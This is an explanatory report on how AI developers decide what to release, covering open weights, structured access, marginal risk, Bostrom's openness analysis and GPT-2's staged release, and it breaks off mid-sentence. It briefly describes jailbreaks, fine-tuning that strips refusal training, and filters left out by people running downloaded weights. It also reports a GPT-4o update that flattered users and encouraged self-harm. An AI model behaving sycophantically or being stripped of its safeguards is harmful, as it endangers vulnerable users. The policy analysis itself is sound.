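# How AI developers decide what to release: publication norms, structured access and marginal risk

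## What can be released, and what a developer can still control afterwards

Releasing an AI system means making some part of it available to people outside the organisation that built it. A release can range from a paper describing a result to the complete system with everything an outsider would need to rebuild it. Developers mostly decide for themselves what to release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reviewed the rules in Europe, the United States, China and Britain and found no commonly adopted standard for when an advanced model should be made available for anyone to download. One company can freely publish a model that another would judge too dangerous.

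Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, tracked prominent systems from 2018 to 2022 and found mostly open releases until 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. After that, the more powerful language models tended to stay closed, especially those of large companies. Solaiman describes all such decisions as difficult because keeping a system closed concentrates power in the few organisations able to build one, while releasing it openly also gives access to people who would misuse it. Since about 2016, researchers have tried to agree on publication norms, which are shared expectations about when and how to publish AI research that someone could misuse.

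### The parts of a release

An AI project produces several things, and a developer can publish some of them and keep the rest private. The least tangible is an idea, such as a new training method or the finding that a known method works at a larger scale. A competent team that hears of it can try it without the original developer's help. A paper that describes the model's design, training settings and results also spares readers much trial and error, though they must still gather data and pay for computing.

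Training code builds a model, while inference code only runs a finished one, so a developer that publishes only inference code shows outsiders how to use its model but very little about how to make another. If the developer releases training data, outsiders can search it for bias or private material, or train their own models on it. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), developers used the Pile, a text collection of about 1,300 gigabytes from the research collective EleutherAI, to train many later models, including Meta's LLaMA.

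A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. They are the expensive part of a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a collaboration of more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the product of that spending. They can run the model on machines they control, study its inner workings and change its behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples.

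A developer can also keep the weights on its own computers and let outsiders use the model as a service, through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Users see less of the model than people who hold its weights, but they can still discover things the developer has not disclosed. For example, Solaiman notes that outsiders worked out the various sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, by testing it through the API.

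The parts an outsider needs depend on what they want to do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that training data may help someone explain a model's outputs, whereas replicating the model requires nearly every component. This is awkward for developers, because data that an auditor would like to inspect is also useful to someone trying to copy the model.

Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own hardware took at least eight high-end Nvidia processors, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. The figure for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with public weights, was $256,000. The barrier is somewhat lower in practice, because a user can rent processors by the hour, pay another company to host the model, or choose a smaller model that runs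 on a personal computer. Even the full price is a tiny fraction of what a leading model costs to develop.

### From internal use to full openness

Solaiman arranged the options as a gradient of six levels. The table follows those levels, with a familiar model for each.

| Release option | What an outsider can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer announces | Everything | Gopher (DeepMind) |
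| Staged release | Use smaller or weaker versions first and the full model later | Stop before the next stage | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted access | Type requests into a website or app | Monitor, change or withdraw the service | ChatGPT (OpenAI) |
| API access | Send requests from other software and, on some services, fine-tune the model | Monitor, change or withdraw the service | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable weights | Run, study and alter the model on private machines | Publish a newer version and hope that users switch | Llama (Meta) |
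| Fully open | Do all of that, and also inspect and reuse the training data and code | Publish a newer version and hope that users switch | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

Staged release does not quite fit the scale, because it describes when a model is released more than how people access it. GPT-2, for example, was released in stages but ended up as an ordinary download. A developer can also restrict a hosted service, an API or a download to approved users, but Solaiman considers this unreliable for downloads, since an approved researcher can pass the file on to a colleague.

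Other classifications differ slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives fine-tuning through an API its own level. It also places BLOOM, a multilingual model built by more than 1,000 researchers, one step short of fully open because its licence restricts how people may use it, whereas Solaiman had counted it as fully open. These differences matter less than the jump in the middle of the table, where weights become public. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, puts the critical boundary there because a developer who releases the weights can no longer update filters, revoke access or shut the system down.

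An open-weight model is one whose weights are public. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that puts few demands on anyone who uses or modifies it. Meta's Llama models do not qualify, because they come with inference code but no training code, and their licence sets restrictive conditions.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. An open-source AI system must come with its parameters, its code and information about its data, all under suitable legal terms. The data requirement was a compromise, in which the information must let a skilled person build a substantially equivalent system but the developer need not make all the data available, as Yann Dietrich put it in comments quoted by InfoQ (2024). Releasing weights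 alone does not meet the definition, under which even the phrase "open source weights" applies only to weights accompanied by the data information and code behind them.

Someone who has only the weights cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check what went into it. But this does little to prevent misuse, because the weights are enough to repurpose a model and a licence is a weak restraint on anyone determined to ignore it. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese users had applied Meta's models to military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

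### After the weights are out

A developer can monitor, change or withdraw a service it runs, but it cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. Almost every later argument about release depends on these two facts.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered as a service. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which users were soon downloading over three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have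 made anyone adopt it. Hugging Face could have taken the files down, which would have deterred casual users but not removed the copies already on other people's machines.

A developer that runs its model as a service can also monitor how people use it. It sees their requests and can set rules for use, look for violations and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Shevlane mentions in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 forbade targeted political advertising. OpenAI could enforce this rule because every request passed through its own computers. Such controls work only if users cannot copy or alter the model to escape them.

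A user who has the weights can escape most of the developer's controls. Many services place filters around the model to catch harmful requests and answers, but anyone running the model privately can leave them out. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but further fine-tuning can undo that training. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

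The developer of an open-weight model must therefore rely on whatever protection it can build in before release. One promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. Filtering makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat the safeguards of any model.

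Control over a service is also imperfect. Users keep finding jailbreaks, ways of phrasing a request that get the model to comply when it should refuse. Control also depends on keeping the weights secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, and someone leaked them 12 days after the launch.

Many legitimate users want open weights because the developer loses control of them. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to another company, and it can rely on having the same version next year. Researchers can examine the model's internals without the developer's permission. Developers who argue for keeping weights private have to count the loss of these benefits.

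### Marginal risk and its baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. A model that can give dangerous instructions may carry little marginal risk if people could get the same instructions just as easily from a search engine or an older model.

Such a judgement needs a stated baseline to compare the release with. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model as capable as a closed service already on the market. Compared with a world without AI, the release may add a great deal of risk. Compared with the closed service, it adds whatever a bad actor gains from using the model without filters or monitoring. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, the release may add almost no risk. People who agree on all the facts about the model can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they use different baselines.

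The choice has become more urgent as the gap between open and closed models has narrowed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead. Zhang warns that comparisons of marginal risk can mislead because a shared baseline is often hard to establish. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and models.

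If developers use the last released model as the baseline for each new one, every increase in risk can look acceptable while the total keeps growing. For example, if ten releases each raised a risk by 5% over the one before, together they would raise it by about 63%.

### The institutions behind the early proposals

Much of the early thinking on release came from Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005 as a small multidisciplinary group to study large questions about humanity's future, including the risks of advanced AI. Its relations with the university's Faculty of Philosophy worsened over time. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

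By then its work on AI policy had moved to a separate organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Allan Dafoe, who taught the international politics of AI at Oxford, founded GovAI within the institute in 2018, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. The immediate reason for the split was that DeepMind, an AI company, had offered Dafoe a senior role, and GovAI explained at the time that the university would not allow a dual appointment. Other alumni have gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of the people who studied release decisions from outside later worked for the companies that make them.

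The technology companies DeepMind, Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI (Suleyman, 2016, *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*). It has since brought in universities, civil society groups and media organisations, and it says on its *About Us* page that it is not a trade group. Its bylaws require as many board directors from non-profits as from companies. The Partnership writes recommendations and encourages organisations to adopt them, but it cannot compel them to.

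### Ten cases, 2016 to 2026

- **2016–2018:** Researchers at Oxford propose that AI developers publish selectively.
- **2019:** OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages.
- **2020:** Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.
- **2021:** The Partnership on AI issues six recommendations on publishing research.
- **2020–2022:** OpenAI offers GPT-3 through an API, and Shevlane proposes structured access.
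- **2023–2024:** Meta's Llama models spread, and researchers set out a framework for marginal risk.
- **From 2024:** Governments apply the marginal-risk test to open weights.
- **2025:** OpenAI tests the marginal risk of gpt-oss before publishing its weights.
- **2026:** Developers decide how to release two models skilled at hacking.
- **2026:** AI systems find weaknesses in cryptography, and developers publish some of the findings and withhold others.

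## The first Oxford proposals for selective openness, 2016 to 2018

OpenAI promised openness when it announced its founding in December 2015. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs would probably be better than a few, and Altman said that even an AI more intelligent than people would be open source. They reasoned that if many people had capable AI systems, those systems could together restrain the occasional bad actor, but that nothing could stop a single dominant AI in the wrong hands.

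Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) quoted the interview in *Should AI Be Open?* and objected to the plan. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes unfinished work, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the testing, so openness gives the most careless developer an advantage. Alexander's objection depended on AI going from feeble to superhuman too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. He thought OpenAI's plan made more sense if progress was slow and AI was easy to control.

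Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) was, he believed, the first academic treatment of the question. The Future of Humanity Institute issued it as a technical report, and *Global Policy* published it in February 2017.

### Several kinds of openness

A developer can be open about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Bostrom treated these as separate choices, because a laboratory might publish its safety methods while keeping its code private. Each choice is also a matter of degree, and even the most open laboratories of 2016 did not broadcast their meetings to outsiders.

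When Bostrom used "openness" without a qualifier, he meant promptly releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. He did not mention model weights in that definition, though most later disputes were about them.

He judged almost any increase in openness to be good in the near term. Ideas and software cost very little to copy, so sharing them lets more people benefit. He expected the effect to be small, since Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already presented their latest research at conferences. He also expected the benefits of faster progress, such as fewer road deaths, to outweigh harms such as job losses and better surveillance tools.

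He allowed exceptions for particular applications, and noted that nobody was asking developers to publish the code for autonomous weapons. But most basic AI research produces general methods, so a laboratory can't publish a new learning algorithm for harmless uses only.

### One laboratory's choice and a rule for everyone

Whether openness speeds up research over a longer period is less clear. If a law or professional custom pushed every developer to publish, companies would find it harder to profit from their own ideas and might spend less on finding new ones. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have described this as a trade-off in which monopoly profits make existing products more expensive but fund the development of new ones.

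Some incentives to do research would survive openness. A company that does its own research stays skilled enough to use other people's, and it has a head start while rivals copy its ideas. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so open laboratories can recruit more easily. Less secrecy would also spare companies some duplicated work. Bostrom could not say whether the gains or the losses would be larger, and he called the effect of a general rule of openness ambiguous.

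The case is simpler when a single laboratory shares its work openly for altruistic reasons, because its rivals can still profit from their own secrets. Bostrom thought such sharing would probably speed progress, especially if the laboratory worked on theory and did not give away a product that others were selling. But he also cited a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which free research can displace so much commercial research that growth falls.

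Publication norms apply to a whole field, so evidence that openness worked well for one laboratory does not show that it would work as a norm. Similarly, a laboratory that stops publishing may lose recruits but do little to slow others down if its rivals keep publishing similar results.

### Why a close race removes the option to pause

Bostrom was mainly interested in the long term, when developers might build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He asked how openness would affect the control problem, which is how to make such a system do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good. Openness could affect both problems by speeding up progress, making the race between developers closer, and drawing in more outsiders.

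Bostrom gave little weight to openness's effect on the speed of AI progress, since he doubted that somewhat more openness would change it much. Faster progress would matter a great deal to someone who gives priority to people now alive, almost 1% of whom die each year, but it would also leave less time for safety research. Bostrom expected safety researchers to share their work anyway, so a general increase in openness would mostly speed up other AI research.

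He worried more about how close the race would be. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the front. Suppose a developer completes a superintelligent system and then needs six months to design, install and test a way of controlling it. It can't do this work earlier because the method depends on the details of the finished system. A developer with a year's lead can stop for six months and still be first. If its rivals are only a month behind, stopping gives the lead to one of them, perhaps one that will not do the safety work at all. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree to wait.

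Making a system safe may also make it perform worse. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead of its rivals could accept the slower speed for a while, but a developer in a close race would fall behind.

The argument holds only if the leading developer would use its lead to work on safety and some of the control work has to come late. If developers could solve the control problem in advance and publish the solution, a close race would do less damage.

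Later theoretical work supports parts of Bostrom's claim. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build AI as capable as people and identifies a "suicide region" in which competition pushes companies to deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

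*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models two companies that know a disaster would permanently end profits for both. The leader can race a chosen distance past the point that is safe, then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. If the companies are level, both can pause, provided they haven't gone too far past the safe point. A close race therefore doesn't always rule out a pause. But both companies in this model fear disaster, whereas Bostrom was worried about a large field in which at least one developer doesn't fear it enough.

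Experimental evidence is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up volunteers and included 338 of them in the main analysis. In each round, a player chose either a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players took the unsafe move about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

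Exploring the data afterwards, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. If both had played safe in the previous round, being ahead made players less likely to take risks. This fits Bostrom's idea that a lead gives a developer room for caution, but the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Every pair played under the same competitive rules, so the experiment did not compare close races with loose ones.

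Racing may in turn reduce openness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which still cites Bostrom's paper, predicts that a race will make developers more secretive, which will make it harder to debate the risks publicly.

### Who gains when developers share ideas

A closer race helps with the political problem, because no single developer is likely to get far enough ahead to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. This was Musk's stated reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom agreed, but warned that a world with many independent powers may be unable to coordinate against a technology that favours attackers, such as a cheap engineered microbe. Many AIs also might not keep one another in check, as Altman hoped they would, because developers who build on the same published code may all copy the same flaw.

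It also matters which developers catch up. If computing power is scarce, sharing ideas helps those who can afford the hardware, mostly governments and rich companies. If hardware is plentiful and only an idea is missing, sharing helps small groups. In a footnote, Bostrom illustrated the effect of group size with a model he called too simple to be realistic.

Suppose that building an AI requires *k* key ideas, and that each researcher hits on any given idea at a rate of *r* per year, independently of the others. The chance that a lone researcher has a particular idea within *y* years is

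p = 1 − e^(−ry)

A group of *n* researchers who tell one another everything has a higher chance of

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

The lone researcher finds all the ideas with probability p^k and the group with probability q^k, so the group is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed. If ry is 0.1 and the group has ten members, p is about 0.095 and q about 0.632, which gives these results:

| Ideas still missing | Lone researcher's chance | Group's chance | Group's advantage |
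|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44 times |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | 293 times |

When one idea is missing, the group of ten is 6.6 times as likely to succeed as one person. Its chance is 63%, the same as the chance that at least one of ten people working separately would succeed. When three ideas are missing, the group is about 293 times as likely to succeed as one person, because its members can combine their discoveries while a lone researcher must make all three.

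Openness reduces the number of ideas that each group must find for itself. In an example where success takes three ideas, publishing two of them raises a lone researcher's chance about 110-fold and a group's only 2.5-fold. Small groups therefore gain most from openness, while large laboratories lose most of the advantage of doing everything in-house, which makes it harder for them to monopolise AI. But Bostrom pointed out that if hardware is plentiful and one last insight is enough, openness also raises the chance that some small group takes control of the future.

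The model leaves out computing power. A leading AI model now costs so much that nobody can build one from published ideas alone, so Bostrom's argument about scarce hardware seems the better guide. It implies that publishing ideas mostly helps other rich organisations, whereas publishing weights also helps people who could never have paid for the training.

### What Bostrom recommended

Openness might also let outsiders help make a system safer. They could help make it more powerful too, so Bostrom looked for reasons why safety would gain more from their help. One was that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, which they can measure. Another was that outsiders may care more about the public good than a company's own staff do. This second reason would not apply to an unusually conscientious laboratory, though Bostrom remarked that most laboratories will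 consider themselves unusually conscientious.

He ended with a separate judgement on each kind of openness.

| Subject of openness | Bostrom's judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good at first, possibly harmful near superintelligence | Spreads benefits now, tightens the race later |
| Data | Much the same as source code | Useful to others, but may contain private information |
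| Safety techniques and risks | Good, if it reveals little else | Helps every developer control its systems |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Builds trust between competitors |

The journal version added a short list of policy implications, in which Bostrom favoured partial openness that lets outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. This is an early argument for selective disclosure, in which a developer publishes some information and withholds the rest.

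The judgement on capabilities remains the least settled. Bostrom cited an earlier model he had built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which developers take greater risks when they know more about one another's progress. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, companies find it harder to keep to a safe pace when they can hide their capabilities, according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

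The first row of the table suggests that a developer could publish now and stop when AI becomes dangerous. Bostrom argued that this strategy weakens the hope that openness would prevent a monopoly, because a developer that can stop publishing whenever it likes has not committed to sharing anything.

### Replies from 2016 and 2017

OpenAI's founders had already settled on this strategy in private. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a correspondent sent Musk Alexander's essay on 2 January 2016, and Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, replied that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He added that sharing everything was still right for now because it helped with recruitment.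 Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange eight years later, when Musk was suing the company.

In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) agreed with Bostrom that developers should be more open about strategy than about technology. Within technology, papers and data seemed to her safer to share than code, since even a skilled reader struggles to reproduce a neural network from a paper. She argued that releasing all the code of a highly capable AI would be extremely unsafe, but that releasing none was impractical because researchers want recognition and need to check one another's results.

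Krakovna therefore suggested publishing the objective function, the part of the code that defines a system's goal, without the code that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then judge the goal without being able to build the system. This suits today's language models poorly, because the objective function alone reveals little about their behaviour, which depends heavily on training data and human feedback. Krakovna also suggested that the leading companies agree on joint guidelines for what to share, an idea that has lasted better.

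Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, taking the opposite position. Hibbard wanted open-source AI and hoped to turn public opinion overwhelmingly against large, secret projects.

A 2017 forum post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, applied the race argument to OpenAI directly. It argued that DeepMind had once been far enough ahead to stop and check its work, but that OpenAI had become a close competitor and, by publishing its results, was helping to create more competitors, some perhaps less careful than either company. The post also said it was more likely that neither company's research was leading towards superintelligence, in which case sharing it was a public good. Applying Bostrom's distinction between early and late openness involves the same uncertainty, since a laboratory may not know which period it is in.

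### The 2018 report on malicious use

The next proposals, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), concerned people who would deliberately use AI to harm others, with technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years. Examples included criminals automating personalised scam emails and governments automating surveillance. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors came from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere. They deliberately left out races between developers. Their reason for withholding research therefore differed from Bostrom's, and it applied to systems far weaker than superintelligence.

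They stressed the benefits of open research and proposed ways of restricting it only as subjects for further study. The first was pre-publication risk assessment, in which researchers would consider what might happen if a capability became widely available, then decide how much to reveal. Computer security researchers already did this, for example by demonstrating that a weakness exists without publishing a working attack.

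The more a developer shared, from a vague description up to source code, a trained model and instructions, the less skill others would need to reproduce the result. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice, which would help fraudsters but also people who test an organisation's defences. They suggested that a coordinating body might hold back a paper until safeguards were ready, while making sure its authors still got credit for being first. They left open whether anyone could reliably tell in advance which capabilities were likely to be abused.

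Another idea was a sharing regime that favours safety and security. Researchers would share sensitive work only with organisations that met certain standards, such as good information security, and that perhaps agreed to random inspections. If these organisations found no harm in wider release, they would publish the work. Companies already exchanged information about cyberattacks in a similar way.

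Central access licensing had the most influential successor of any of the proposals. Customers would use an AI system in the provider's data centres without receiving its code. The provider could forbid malicious uses in its terms and take legal action against customers who broke them. It could also limit how fast anyone used the system, which might make a mass campaign of personalised scams too expensive to run. Companies already sold image recognition and similar services this way for commercial reasons, and Brundage and colleagues saw that the arrangement could also serve security.

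OpenAI offered GPT-3 in much this form two years later, through an API with rules of use, and Shevlane then developed the approach into a general proposal for structured access. The 2018 report also anticipated several difficulties. Someone who sends a model enough requests may be able to copy it. Well-meaning researchers lose access to the underlying technology too, so central access does little for the outside safety work that Bostrom wanted. It also gives the provider a lot of power, and some people at the workshop considered concentrated power the biggest threat from AI. Finally, central access works only if outsiders can't build something equivalent.

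Brundage and colleagues expected limits on sharing code to hinder mainly less capable criminals, because some developers would ignore the limits and well-funded attackers could steal the code. They also warned companies not to cite misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was competition, and asked anyone who adopted such restrictions to explain their reasons publicly.

Clark, an OpenAI employee who co-wrote the report, presented the company's new Charter to the US Congress in April 2018 (Clark, 2018). In the Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to success first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI also expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, but thought sharing research on safety, policy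 and standards would become more important. This was close to the division Bostrom had recommended. OpenAI also removed a line about openly sharing its "plans and capabilities" from its mission statement that year, as the software developer Simon Willison found by comparing versions.

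## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had predicted in its Charter that it would publish less, and in February 2019 it did. It had trained a language model, GPT-2, on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more, though it sometimes changed the subject abruptly or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. On familiar topics, about half its attempts were reasonable.

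On 14 February OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and code for generating text with it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the full model. Bostrom and the 2018 report on malicious use had discussed this kind of selective disclosure. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse.

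OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called its release decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was the right one.

### Four releases in nine months

At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted staged release in May, when it published a second, larger version of GPT-2.

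| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Why OpenAI still held back larger versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | People might produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | 23% | The full model carried a substantially higher risk of misuse, and research on bias, detection and misuse was unfinished |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Partners were still studying the full model |
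| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Nothing larger remained |

OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. The August date comes from OpenAI's blog feed and the November date from the technology news site Synced (2019).

OpenAI's reasons for continuing the release changed over time. In May it released the 355-million-parameter version, thinking that many groups could already train a similar model. It gave the two larger versions to selected partners and published about 250,000 text samples from each model size and sampling setting, so that anyone could study the full model's writing without its weights.

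By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size version. Hugging Face also decided not to release a large GPT-2 model it had used in a demonstration, and the start-up AI21 Labs released its own text generator only at the size of the public GPT-2. By November other developers had released larger models, but OpenAI still completed its staged release to give the field a full example of one.

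### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed text generated by GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen the GPT-2 samples to imitate how a disinformation campaign would work, so the result reflects a person using GPT-2 more than the model alone.

In a later Cornell study, readers rated the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a 10-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase from the 774-million version as a reason to publish the full model. In effect, it judged marginal risk against its own previous release. The increase from the 355-million version was more than four times as large.

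OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a working system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. Suppose 1% of the articles on a website are machine-written, and a detector classifies 95% of both kinds correctly. Out of 10,000 articles, it flags 95 of the 100 machine-written ones, but also 495 of the 9,900 written by people, so about five out of six flagged articles were written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine out of ten flagged articles would be machine-written. OpenAI also found that fine-tuning a model made its text harder to detect.

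An extremism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. This showed that extremists could misuse the model, but OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. People were using the smaller versions to complete code and correct grammar, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

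OpenAI chose the partners who received early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later recommended giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board", because auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they report something unflattering.

### Replication, access on request and immediate release

The February announcement divided researchers. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the model, arguing that fake media had never been easier to make and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth. Others thought withholding it was futile, or a way of getting publicity. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) argued for release by analogy with software security, a comparison that Shevlane and Dafoe soon questioned.

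In late August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of a full-size replica of GPT-2 to show that withholding the model was futile. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, yet two students with no experience of language modelling had copied it. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. The students rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and their model scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they reported.

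They also adapted code from Grover, a similar model that another team had published since February, and reused most of its training settings. OpenAI's decision to withhold its own training code mattered less once an equivalent was public. Other replicas were less convincing. The developer of one admitted in *Addendum* that it was not identical to OpenAI's model and that the evaluation had mixed training data with test data.

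Because of the replica, OpenAI's policy kept a full-size model of this kind from the public for about six months instead of nine. People were still downloading the students' substitute for the withheld training data nearly 500,000 times a month in April 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built Grover both to write fake news and to detect it. Readers rated Grover's rewrites of propaganda as more trustworthy than the originals. The team published the code and smaller models but at first gave the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, only to researchers who applied. The University of Washington's *Application to download RealNews dataset*, which also covers the largest Grover model, asks applicants to state their employer, job and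 purpose and to agree to a licence.

In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers, a member of the team, said that more than 30 research groups had received the model this way. Zellers argued that Grover was not yet good enough to do much damage without a lot of human work, and that a serious adversary could afford the $35,000 needed to build one. Zellers was unhappy with the application process, which took time and followed rules the team had made up itself. On 17 September the team dropped the process and let anyone download the largest model, according to the notes accompanying the *Grover* code.

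Zellers and Cohen both argued that defenders needed the weights because a text generator is also the best detector of its own writing. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) partly supports the claim about detection. The largest Grover model correctly classified 92% of articles in a mix of its own writing and real news. Among detectors of roughly 350 million parameters, Grover scored about 80% and Google's language model BERT 68%.

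But a detector built from Grover, and trained only on Grover's fake news, also identified GPT-2's articles with 96% accuracy. Defenders therefore needed access to some large model, but not necessarily to GPT-2. When a detector had been trained on only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover, adding articles from the next-largest version raised its accuracy from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 78%. This is an argument for staged release, since defenders can use an early, weak version to prepare for a stronger one.

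Unlike OpenAI, the software company Salesforce published all the trained versions of its language model CTRL at once, in September. The largest had 1.63 billion parameters. *CTRL* (2019) argues that voluntary moratoriums have a poor record of controlling technologies with many uses. Before the release, Salesforce asked experts at the Partnership on AI to review its plans and held an exercise to imagine possible misuses. It published the model with a code of conduct, which it acknowledged had no legal force, and asked users to email the company about how they were using the model.

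CTRL gave users more control over the text than GPT-2 did. A user could enter a made-up web address containing a news site's name, a date and a subject, and the model would write a matching article. Zellers had said that propagandists needed this kind of control and that existing models largely lacked it. Salesforce's precautions after release depended almost entirely on users' cooperation, so they were unlikely to reveal much about people who meant harm.

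### A menu of release practices

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, argued in July that researchers were wrong to treat release as a choice between open and closed. They divided it into three decisions:

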